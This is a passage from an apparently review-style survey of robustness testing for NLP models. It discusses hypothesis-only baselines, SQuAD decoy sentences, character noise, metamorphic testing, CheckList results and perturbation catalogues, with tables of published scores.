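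A model would score near 35% by giving almost every pair the same label. That could be a reasonable response to an empty premise, which supports and rules out very little. The same model might still rely on a word like "nobody" when a premise is present. Nie and Bansal's model could also have scored higher because its encoder produces the same vector for the hypothesis with or without the premise, so any cue in the hypothesis survives the deletion. In a transformer, by contrast, removing the premise can change the vector of every remaining word.

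Changing the premise is more informative than removing it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label. In one pair, the original premise has a little girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. The new premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that looks only at the hypothesis would still give the old, now incorrect label.

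The smaller version of RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited pairs right, while the word-counting model got 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that full models might ignore the premise, but doesn't prove that they do. Their result is much stronger evidence than the deletion test that transformers relate the two sentences.

But a model can use the premise and the cues together. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set but only 42% on the edited pairs whose label had changed from neutral to entailment. Zhou and colleagues' scores also suggest that the cues mattered. On SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, the three large transformers scored 82% to 84%, about nine or ten points below their scores on SNLI as a whole. ESIM's gap was 13 points. Some of these pairs are probably harder for other reasons too, so the gap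 doesn't measure exactly how much the cues help. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the dataset.

### Decoy sentences on SQuAD

For question answering, Aspillaga and colleagues took the four kinds of decoy from Jia and Liang. The table gives exact match in per cent.

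| Model | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 64.6 | 55.9 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 52.5 |

With one randomly chosen decoy (AddOneSent), the transformers were more robust than the recurrent model in both absolute and relative terms. They lost 15.5 to 17.9 points (18% to 22% of their original scores), while Match-LSTM lost 30.8 points (51%). The transformers' losses were still much larger than the 3.4 points of F1 that people lost in Jia and Liang's experiment.

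Aspillaga and colleagues ran AddSent's search for the worst decoy sentence separately for each transformer. RoBERTa scored 61.5% on the decoys selected against itself and 66.0% to 68.0% on those selected against other models. BERT scored 55.9% on its own decoys and at least 60.8% on the others. Even when there are only a handful of sentences to choose from, selecting the decoy against the model being tested lowers its score by a few more points.

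For AddAny and AddCommon, Aspillaga and colleagues reused the strings of words that Jia and Liang had built against Match-LSTM and BiDAF in 2017, without running a new search on the transformers. The transformers lost about 1 to 2 points on AddCommon and 6 to 11 on AddAny. Aspillaga and colleagues rightly infer that such strings are very specific to the model they were made for. The scores don't show how the transformers would do against strings made for them.

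The 2017 experiments had already found AddAny strings much weaker against models other than their target. The strings also lost most of their effect against a second copy of Match-LSTM that differed from the 2017 copy only in its learned parameters. Aspillaga and colleagues had to use this second copy because Jia and Liang's was no longer available. It had an exact-match score of 38.3% on strings that had reduced the 2017 copy's F1 to 7.6.

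The caption describes the AddAny and AddCommon scores as each model's worst across the different sets of strings, but nearly all of them equal the average of the detailed results in the appendix. The worst AddAny scores there are 76.3% for RoBERTa, 78.0% for XLNet and 68.8% for BERT. The difference is small, and none of these figures is a worst case in the sense that matters for an attack.

### Noise in every word

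The last set of tests applied Belinkov and Bisk's five kinds of noise to SQuAD. The NLI spelling test changes one word, but here the program altered every word of the passage that it could. It left the question alone and adjusted the correct answer to match the altered text. With the middle letters shuffled, one passage begins "Maluqi, a tsuretd lteneitnau, was given cmmnoad of the Monogl focres", and the model has to find out who commanded the Mongol forces. Exact match in per cent was:

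| Model | Original | Natural | Swap | Middle random | Keyboard | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 54.9 | 46.1 | 32.2 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 57.4 | 43.0 | 31.9 | 27.2 | 4.4 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 47.7 | 33.8 | 28.6 | 23.1 | 5.5 |
| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

The transformers held up better than Match-LSTM on every kind of noise except the fully random one, where all four models scored close to zero. Aspillaga and colleagues give no human scores for these passages. People can read much text with shuffled middle letters, but most would probably also fail on a passage in which every word is an anagram. We can therefore learn little about the models from their scores on fully random noise.

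Aspillaga and colleagues were surprised that keyboard typos, which change one letter of a word, lowered scores more than swaps, which move two. RoBERTa scored 30.4% with keyboard typos and 46.1% with swaps. The researchers offer two possible explanations, which they leave to further study. The tokens of a word with swapped letters may have vectors closer to those of the original word, or swaps may be more common in real misspellings and so have appeared more often in the pre-training data.

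The finding also holds for Match-LSTM, with 9.4% and 17.8%, though the paper describes it as one about transformers. Belinkov and Bisk had seen it in translation systems in 2017. Match-LSTM looks up whole words rather than subword tokens, so subword tokenization can't explain every case.

A simpler possible explanation is that the two kinds of noise affect different words. Belinkov and Bisk's swap rule leaves words of up to three letters intact, while their keyboard rule changes them. If Aspillaga and colleagues copied the rules exactly, passages with swaps kept words such as "the", "of", "was" and "not", while passages with keyboard typos lost them. To tell the explanations apart, a tester would need to apply both kinds of noise to the same words.

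Human misspellings harmed the transformers least, as in the 2017 translation experiments. Aspillaga and colleagues think the models had seen many such errors in pre-training and learned useful vectors for them. The comparison with Match-LSTM gives this some support, since the transformers scored 9 to 14 points higher with human errors than with swaps, while Match-LSTM, which had no comparable pre-training, scored only 2 points higher. The number of altered words may again differ between the tests.

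Aspillaga and colleagues warn against taking these scores as estimates for real use, because some of the noise and decoys are far more aggressive than anything a deployed system is likely to meet. Since nobody misspells every word they can, they regard the score on human errors as a kind of lower bound on how well a model would do with ordinary misspellings. The aim of the severe tests in general was to find weak points and, in some cases, to put an upper limit on the harm noise can do.

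### Are better models more robust?

On SQuAD, the models that scored higher on the original questions also did better on the altered ones. Aspillaga and colleagues take this as a sign that reading ability was improving "in a balanced fashion" and that the gains didn't come from memorisation.

The conclusion rests mainly on the gap between Match-LSTM and the transformers. The order among the transformers often changes. RoBERTa had the highest original score on both tasks, but it came first on only eight of the fifteen tests (six for matched NLI pairs and nine for SQuAD). XLNet beat it on word overlap, negation, antonyms, AddSent, AddAny and human misspellings, in some cases by a tiny margin. On fully random noise, RoBERTa came last of the four models, behind Match-LSTM. The order also changes among the NLI baselines. Nie and Bansal's model scored four points above the BiLSTM on the original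 data but below it on all four tests that alter MultiNLI pairs.

Some of these reversals could be due to chance in single runs, but one in Zhou and colleagues' ten-run averages is harder to dismiss. RoBERTa scored three points higher than BERT on ordinary pairs, but two points lower on negation and slightly lower on word overlap. RoBERTa's additional pre-training text raised its score on ordinary pairs but apparently didn't help with negation or word overlap.

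The link between ordinary accuracy and robustness also weakens among versions of one model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared versions of BERT that differed only in the random seeds used for pre-training and fine-tuning. Their MultiNLI scores varied by less than one percentage point, while most stress-test scores varied substantially more. A version's rank on MultiNLI was a poor predictor of its rank on most of the stress tests. For HANS, a set of sentences built to expose syntactic shortcuts, the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Because the MultiNLI scores were so close, this doesn't rule out a link across models that are further apart. But a developer who picks the best of several similar models by ordinary score may not get the most robust one.

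In an appendix, Aspillaga and colleagues write that higher accuracy goes with greater robustness only on average, and they give an exception. The question was which company took over Edison Machine Works. The right answer was General Electric, but all three transformers answered Stark Industries, which came from the decoy sentence "Stark Industries took over Calpine Device Well". XLNet gave the wrong answer a probability of 43.3%, BERT 75.5%, and RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three on the original questions, 99.9%.

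## Testing without labels: metamorphic relations and CheckList, 1998 to 2020

Aspillaga and colleagues could score BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa only because other people had already labelled MultiNLI and SQuAD. A company that wants to test a model on its own customers' messages usually has plenty of text but few labels. Software engineers had faced the same problem with ordinary programs. The solution that three of them published in 1998 later became part of CheckList, a method for testing language models.

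### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is a way to determine whether an output is correct. For MultiNLI, the oracle is the majority vote of five people. The *oracle problem* arises when a program has no oracle, or only one that is impractical to use.

A program that finds the shortest route between two places is a standard example. Anyone can check that the roads on the proposed route exist. But confirming that no other route is shorter may require comparing it with every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of places.

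Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed testing a program by running it a second time on a related input and comparing the outputs. For example, if all the roads run both ways, the shortest routes out and back must be the same length. A route-finding program that gives 34 km one way and 31 km the other has made at least one mistake, and the tester can see this without knowing the true distance.

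They wanted to make better use of tests that a program had already passed, which testers usually set aside. One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, a faulty version correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The tester can then search for 18 and 40, which must be in fifth and seventh place. The program fails both searches because it skips a number whenever it moves to the upper half.

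In 1998, the new tests targeted mistakes programmers commonly make in a particular kind of program. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), described a more general method that works whether or not the program's first output was right.

### From numbers to sentences

For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 1,234.5 can still test a program that squares numbers. The program should return the same output for 1,234.5 and −1,234.5, because $x^2 = (-x)^2$. If the outputs differ, the program is wrong.

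A program meant to square numbers may still be wrong even if it gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. A program that only dropped the minus sign, or one that calculated $x^4$, would pass this test. Adding a second rule, that doubling the input must quadruple the output, catches both of these faults but not a program that calculates $3x^2$. A correct program must satisfy every such rule, but satisfying several may not be enough to make a program correct.

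*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from NLI. GPT-4 answered "neutral" when given a premise and a hypothesis about a man performing, but "entailment" when the premise was paraphrased. The two premises meant the same thing, so at least one answer had to be wrong.

The rule behind such a test is a *metamorphic relation*. For a program $f$ and two or more inputs, Cho and colleagues define it as an input relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ that implies an output relation $\mathcal{R}_o$:

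$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\Rightarrow\mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)),\qquad n\ge 2$$

In the GPT-4 example, $x_1$ is the original pair of sentences, or *source input*, and $x_2$ is the pair with the paraphrased premise, or *follow-up input*. The input relation is that the two pairs differ only by the paraphrase, and the output relation is $f(x_1)=f(x_2)$. A *violation* occurs when the input relation holds and the output relation doesn't. The violation rate is the share of tested groups with a violation. In the sorted-list example, the follow-up inputs depend on the program's first output, so that example needs the slightly broader definition in the 2018 review.

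A violation doesn't show which output is wrong. GPT-4's first answer was correct, since the man could have been playing at home, but a person had to read the sentences to find that out. The test also misses an error when a model gives the same wrong label twice, because the relation still holds.

Relations about language are also less exact than relations about numbers. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether Orange County, California, requires airplanes to be quiet. It answered "yes", but changed its answer to "no" when they replaced "quiet" with "silent". They count this as a failure, but a county can require quiet aircraft without requiring silent ones. Such false alarms are common. Cho and colleagues confirmed only 62% of the violations they checked by hand.

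### Three kinds of relation

Testers of language systems mostly use three output relations:

| Relation | Change to the input | What must hold for the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Paraphrase the premise of an NLI pair | The label stays the same |
| Difference | Replace "before" with "after" in a question | The answer changes |
| Directional | Add an insult to a customer's message | The sentiment score does not become more positive |

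Many stress tests use label-preserving perturbations, so a tester can turn them into metamorphic tests based on equivalence relations. For the 2018 negation test, the tester would compare a model's answers with and without "and false is not true" and ignore the official labels.

Difference relations have more exceptions. Changing "before" to "after" in "Who was US president before Abraham Lincoln?" changes the answer, but if the question is about Benjamin Harrison, the answer is Grover Cleveland both times. In NLI, negating the hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction but leaves a neutral pair neutral. A test that requires a different label is therefore wrong for every neutral pair, and a tester without labels can't remove those pairs beforehand. Requiring the *opposite* label, with neutral as its own opposite, avoids the problem.

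Directional relations suit outputs that have an order, such as scores and counts. Racharak and colleagues give the example of a search engine, which should find more pages for "software" than for "software testing".

Language researchers were slow to adopt the method. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers on language tasks, all published in 2018 or later. Equivalence was the most common output relation, followed by difference.

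### The CheckList matrix

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues combined metamorphic relations with small labelled tests in a method called CheckList. They took the metamorphic part from Segura's *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (2016). CheckList uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on commercial systems whose code and training data are secret.

A tester fills in a table. Each row is a *capability*, meaning something a model needs to handle in order to do its task, and each column is a type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities as a starting point:

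| Capability | Example of what a model should get right |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are different questions |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms, categories) | Becoming "more optimistic" is the same as becoming "less pessimistic" |
| Robustness | "No thakns" means "no thanks" |
| Named entities | Replacing Cuba with Canada does not make a tweet more or less positive |
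| Fairness | "I am a black woman" is a neutral statement |
| Time | Eating before 10pm is not eating after 10pm |
| Negation | "The food is not poor" is not a complaint |
| Coreference | In a sentence about Melissa and Antonio, "he" is Antonio |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" differs from "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" |
| Logic | If one question duplicates another, the reverse is also true |

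The columns are the three test types. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers, much like the unit tests for one small part of a program. For negation, one such test contains sentences like "I didn't love the food", which a sentiment model should label negative.

An *invariance test* applies a label-preserving perturbation, such as changing a place name in a tweet, and checks that the prediction stays the same. It is equivalent to what metamorphic testing calls an equivalence relation.

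A *directional expectation test* checks that the output changes as specified, or at least not in the wrong direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The expected result can also be a specific label. If two questions ask about the population of England and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, the model should label the pair as not duplicates.

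Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList summary for Google's sentiment system does not cover every combination of capability and test type. It gives failure rates for all three test types under vocabulary (15.0%, 16.2% and 34.6%), but for negation it has only a minimum functionality test, with a failure rate of 76.4%.

### Templates and labels

Writing hundreds of examples by hand is slow, so CheckList generates them from templates. The sentence about the food comes from this one:

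> I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

The tester lists words for each slot in a template, and the software produces every combination. Three negations, four positive verbs and ten things make 120 sentences. To help fill the lists, the software uses RoBERTa to predict a missing word. For "I really … the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive and negative verbs for use in other templates.

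Of the three test types, only minimum functionality tests need labels. One label covers every sentence generated from a template, because they should all have the same answer, so a mistake in that label would mislabel them all. Ribeiro and colleagues' results table lists "negative" as the expected label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." This is probably a misprint rather than an error in the test itself, since RoBERTa failed only 3.0% of the cases in that test.

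Invariance and directional tests need no labels for the original texts. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled tweets to airlines. Some directional tests expect a specific label, but the edit determines what it is. For example, if two questions both ask for the population of England, changing England to Turkey in one of them means they are no longer duplicates.

### What CheckList found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film reviews, on which the models scored 92.7% and 94.8%. The table gives failure rates in per cent for some of the tests. An invariance test counts as failed only if the predicted label changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1.

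| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly neutral sentences | Minimum functionality | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Plainly positive or negative sentences | Minimum functionality | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
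| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Minimum functionality | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random web link or user name | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

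Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, so averaging the figures wouldn't give an overall error rate. BERT and RoBERTa's failures on neutral sentences are uninformative, because their training data had only positive and negative labels.

The negation results are more serious. About 18% of the film reviews used for validation contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. But it failed most of the test sentences where the negation comes at the end or is far from the word it applies to. RoBERTa did much better on both kinds. A preference for one label can't explain its better results, because the sentence about the plane should not be labelled negative and the one about the pilot should be.

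Ribeiro and colleagues were surprised that the two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, beat the commercial systems on almost every test that didn't depend on neutral predictions. In the published selection of tests, that lead comes mainly from the minimum functionality tests. On the five invariance tests, Microsoft's system did about as well as the research models.

In the fairness tests, the commercial systems correctly treated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. But BERT always predicted negative sentiment when the template contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive sentiment when it contained "Asian" or "straight".

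The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa scored about 91% on the ordinary dataset, above human accuracy, but RoBERTa failed nearly every test on the active and passive voice. It treated "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as different questions, and "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as duplicates. A rule based only on the order of the names would produce both errors. But RoBERTa also treated "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates, which that rule would mark as different.

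For question answering, Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT-large fine-tuned on SQuAD. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and similar sentences, it wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the names reversed, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary", it wrongly chose the woman in 60.5% of cases where the man was the secretary, and the man in 4.0% of cases where the woman was. These passages are much shorter than the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD. Their length may have raised the failure rates in general, but it can't explain why the errors depend on gender and profession.

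### Two user studies

To find out if CheckList helps people who already test their models thoroughly, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many faults they hadn't known about. They also said CheckList had made them test some capabilities much more thoroughly, even ones they already had a benchmark for, such as negation. The session had no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code, so it doesn't show how much the team would have found in five hours of its usual testing.

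The other study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience in language processing each spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. A third of them worked unaided, a third received descriptions of the capabilities, and the last third received both the descriptions and the template tools. The table gives averages per person. Participants rated the severity of each fault themselves from 1 to 5, and the last row gives the number rated 3 or higher.

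| | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list of capabilities, which alone raised the number of faults found per person from 2.2 to 5.5. Adding templates multiplied the number of examples by about forty but raised the number of faults by less than one per person. Sentences from one template tend to pass or fail together, as the pairs in the 2018 negation test did, so another 190 of them may add little to what the first few showed.

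Each group had six people, so the small difference between the two aided groups could be due to chance. The severity ratings seem reliable, since someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall. But participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study provides no evidence about the invariance and directional tests, which are the metamorphic part of CheckList.

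### Testing only what the author thought of

The main objection to templates and metamorphic relations is that they reveal only the faults their author thought to look for. For example, the unaided participants covered about three capabilities each, mostly the same ones. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that passing their fairness tests doesn't make a model fair and that their list of capabilities is incomplete. Racharak and colleagues, who ran similar tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, likewise write that results depend on the quality and diversity of the perturbations.

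A list of capabilities can partly overcome the limits of a tester's imagination. Participants who used it covered more than twice as many capabilities as those without it. Together they came up with equivalents of almost all the minimum functionality tests that the researchers had written for the task, plus some new ones. The Microsoft team added tests for sentiment in hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and for complaints that depend on an expectation, such as a customer's report that there was no air conditioning.

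Invariance tests also require less foresight than templates, because the tester chooses the change but not the text. Racharak and colleagues used a script that swapped letters at random, so they didn't need to suspect that a particular word would cause trouble. Gemini answered "yes" when asked if the United States Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, and "no" when the script misspelled the disease as "scleorsis".

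The most direct evidence comes from ordinary software. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, trained computer science students to write metamorphic relations for five Java programs into which a tool had inserted faults. A few diverse relations, even ones the students found unsystematically, detected about as many faults as a full oracle. Diversity mattered more than cleverness, which supports CheckList's approach of prompting people to test many different capabilities. But the programs had clear specifications, so a relation was either right or wrong, and each faulty version had a single altered operation. A language model has no such specification, and its faults may affect one verb or profession but not another, so a few relations will probably miss more of them.

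## Kinds of perturbation and whether they keep the meaning, 2021 to 2026

CheckList helped testers think of more weaknesses, but they still had to write or choose each test. Another approach is to build a catalogue of ready-made perturbations that a program can apply to any text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) provides fourteen, and *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides eighty.

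The catalogues group their entries differently, but nearly all entries belong to one of six kinds, defined by what changes. The table shows each kind applied to a sentence from an imaginary film review and gives the sentiment a model should predict.

| What changes | Example | Expected sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | I loved the opening scene of this film. | Positive |
| Characters | I lvoed the opening scene of this film. | Positive |
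| Words | I adored the opening scene of this film. | Positive |
| Syntax | It was the opening scene of this film that I loved. | Positive |
| Added text | I loved the opening scene of this film and true is true. | Positive |
| Layout | The original words, with a line break after "scene" | Positive |
| Meaning | I hated the opening scene of this film. | Negative |

A perturbation rule that gives the right expected answer for one sentence can give the wrong one for another. These errors can go unnoticed when a catalogue's rules are applied to thousands of texts that nobody reads.

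### Fourteen small errors

Moradi and Samwald wanted to imitate the slightly faulty text that people type, rather than the worst case an attacker could find. They tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, along with ELMo, a recurrent model that builds each word's vector from its letters. They used five tasks: sorting questions by type, judging the sentiment of film reviews, finding names in news stories, rating how similar two texts are, and picking the sentence that answers a question. They fine-tuned the models on clean text and altered only the test texts.

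The table shows the results for question sorting, with one edit per question. The scores are percentages.

| Perturbation | Example | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 84.8 |
| Insert a letter | firsdt | 77.4 | 79.2 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Delete a letter | discovred | 76.2 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Replace with a keyboard neighbour | Monister | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
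| Swap two letters | lnaguage | 76.5 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| Repeat a letter | heartts | 78.8 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Common misspelling | florescent | 58.4 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| Change the case | OCTOPUS | 78.3 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Delete a word | How much a ticket for the Titanic? | 75.1 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| Repeat a word | another name name for vitamin B1 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 82.8 |
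| Use synonyms | "precious stone" becomes "valued rock" | 65.7 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| Add or remove a negation | What planet is not known as the "red" planet? | 89.1 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 83.5 |
| Singular or plural verb | What do a barometer measure? | 88.2 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| Change the tense | "are" becomes "were" | 89.0 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 81.2 |
| Change the word order | the common most color eye | 74.5 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 62.9 |

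A single typo lowered RoBERTa's score by 12 to 17 points here, compared with under 5 in the 2020 NLI test. These questions are short, so a typo is more likely to fall in the word that determines the answer. RoBERTa classified a question about the "lenght of the caostline" of the state of Alaska as one about a state instead of a distance.

ELMo had the lowest scores on clean text, but its scores fell the least under character edits on all five tasks. On question classification, it lost 8.8 points on average, while the transformers lost 16 to 17. Moradi and Samwald attribute ELMo's smaller losses to its character-based vectors. They also think XLNet performed best under changed word order because its pre-training used shuffled prediction orders.

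Common misspellings, which are human errors, did by far the most harm in Moradi and Samwald's tests, whereas human errors did less harm than artificial ones in the translation experiments of 2017 and the SQuAD tests of 2020. They do not explain the difference. Their rule replaces words that appear on a Wikipedia list of misspellings, and it may have changed a different number of words than the other perturbations did.

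Negation had little effect on question sorting because it rarely changes the right category. The answer to the question about the red planet is a planet with or without "not" in the question. On film reviews, where negation matters much more, RoBERTa's score fell from 94.0% to 83.9%.

### Changes made for one task

TextFlint has 20 perturbations for any task and 60 for specific tasks. Gui and colleagues took ideas from linguistics, such as Grice's rules of conversation, which they used to design edits that give a reader too much information or irrelevant details. They report over 67,000 evaluations of 95 models.

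Edits designed for one task exposed much larger faults. When Gui and colleagues wrote out abbreviated names in full, the average F1 of ten models for finding names fell from 91.1 to 65.1, though joining unrelated sentences lowered it by less than two points. In another test, models had to identify the sentiment towards one item in a restaurant review. Changing "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" makes the correct answer for the burgers negative. Average accuracy on such edits fell from 86.8% to 31.2%, which suggests that the models often kept their original answer or used the sentiment of the wrong item.

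The scores don't support Gui and colleagues' inference that most of the models are almost unusable in practice. The edits target known weaknesses, and the researchers did not measure how often real texts contain the same difficulties.

*Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2021) adapted stress tests to medicine. The models had to mark names of chemicals and diseases in research abstracts. One perturbation replaced a letter in each medical word with one next to it on the keyboard, another swapped two adjacent letters, and a third replaced names with medical synonyms.

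BioBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on biomedical papers, had an F1 of 86.3 for diseases in one test set. The score fell to 40.7 with keyboard errors, 47.3 with swaps and 36.6 with synonyms. Synonyms lowered the score most, although they changed only about a tenth of the tokens. Adding synonyms to the training data raised the score on the synonym test to 81.9. The synonyms in training and testing came from the same medical vocabulary, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with it.

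Araujo and colleagues conclude that BERT-based models are generally better prepared for such tests, but in their own keyboard-error results, BioELMo, the biomedical version of ELMo, beat BioBERT on all four comparisons, by 9 to 25 points.

### How a typo disturbs a transformer

Both results for ELMo are consistent with how typos affect subword tokens. When a typo splits a familiar word, a transformer has to recover the word from the pieces and the context. The split also shifts the position of every later token. ELMo builds its word vectors from letters, so they don't depend on such splits.

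Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of large language models that do this repair. A correctly spelled word can also arrive in pieces, so they compared three versions of each text: clean, misspelled, and correctly spelled but split into as many tokens as the misspelled one. In the third version, "young" might reach the model as "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron (one number computed inside a layer) by:

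$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

Here $s_n$ is the neuron's average activity on each version of the texts. A high $\Delta_n$ means that the neuron responds to the typo itself and not only to the extra tokens. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". Every model had many of them in the middle layers, where models combine information from the wider context.

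Switching these neurons off lowered the accuracy of the smallest Gemma 2 model on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But accuracy on clean definitions fell even more, from 100% to 84%. In the larger Gemma models, accuracy also fell at least as much on clean text as on misspelled text. Tsuji and colleagues accept that the neurons also process general features of grammar and word form. The experiment shows that the neurons are important, but not that they mainly repair typos.

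Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured the effects of six perturbations on outputs, internal vectors and attention heads. They used four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and 300 passages from Wikipedia. There was no task with correct answers. One output measure was the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model finds the next token harder to predict:

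$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

The other measure was output divergence, the edit distance between the texts generated from the clean and perturbed inputs, divided by the length of the longer text. The table gives both for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 5%.

| Perturbation | Unit changed | NLL | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.92 | 0.00 |
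| Random characters | Character | 6.10 | 0.54 |
| Keyboard typos | Character | 5.91 | 0.51 |
| Random tokens | Token | 4.81 | 0.18 |
| Random words | Word | 4.67 | 0.21 |
| Synonyms | Word | 4.21 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled order | Tokens in one stretch of the text | 4.37 | 0.11 |

Character noise changes many more words than whole-word replacement does at the same rate. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error ($1-0.95^5$). This may be part of why character noise seems far more harmful.

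The internal measurements have a similar problem. Chan and colleagues compared the model's vectors on clean and perturbed text, position by position. Similarity was lowest with character noise and typos and stayed fairly high with shuffled order. But when a typo adds a token, later positions hold different words in the two texts, so the comparison mixes damage to the vectors with a shift in position. They also estimated how many independent directions the vectors vary in. At higher perturbation rates, character noise lowered this number in the early layers, while random tokens raised it the most.

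Chan and colleagues studied attention heads only in the smallest GPT-2, which has 144. They ran the model on perturbed text, replaced one head's output with its output on the clean text, and checked how much the prediction recovered. Recovery tended to be greater for heads that copy the tokens they attend to, with correlations of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling, but they don't claim that copying caused the recovery. They could not run this experiment on typos, because it requires the same number of tokens in both texts, so we still know little about which heads help a model cope with misspellings.

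Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) asked why some perturbations hurt models more than others. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, they tested eight perturbations on a recurrent model, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The more easily a model learned to detect a perturbation from a few examples, the less robust it was to that perturbation in a test.

### When an edit changes the right answer

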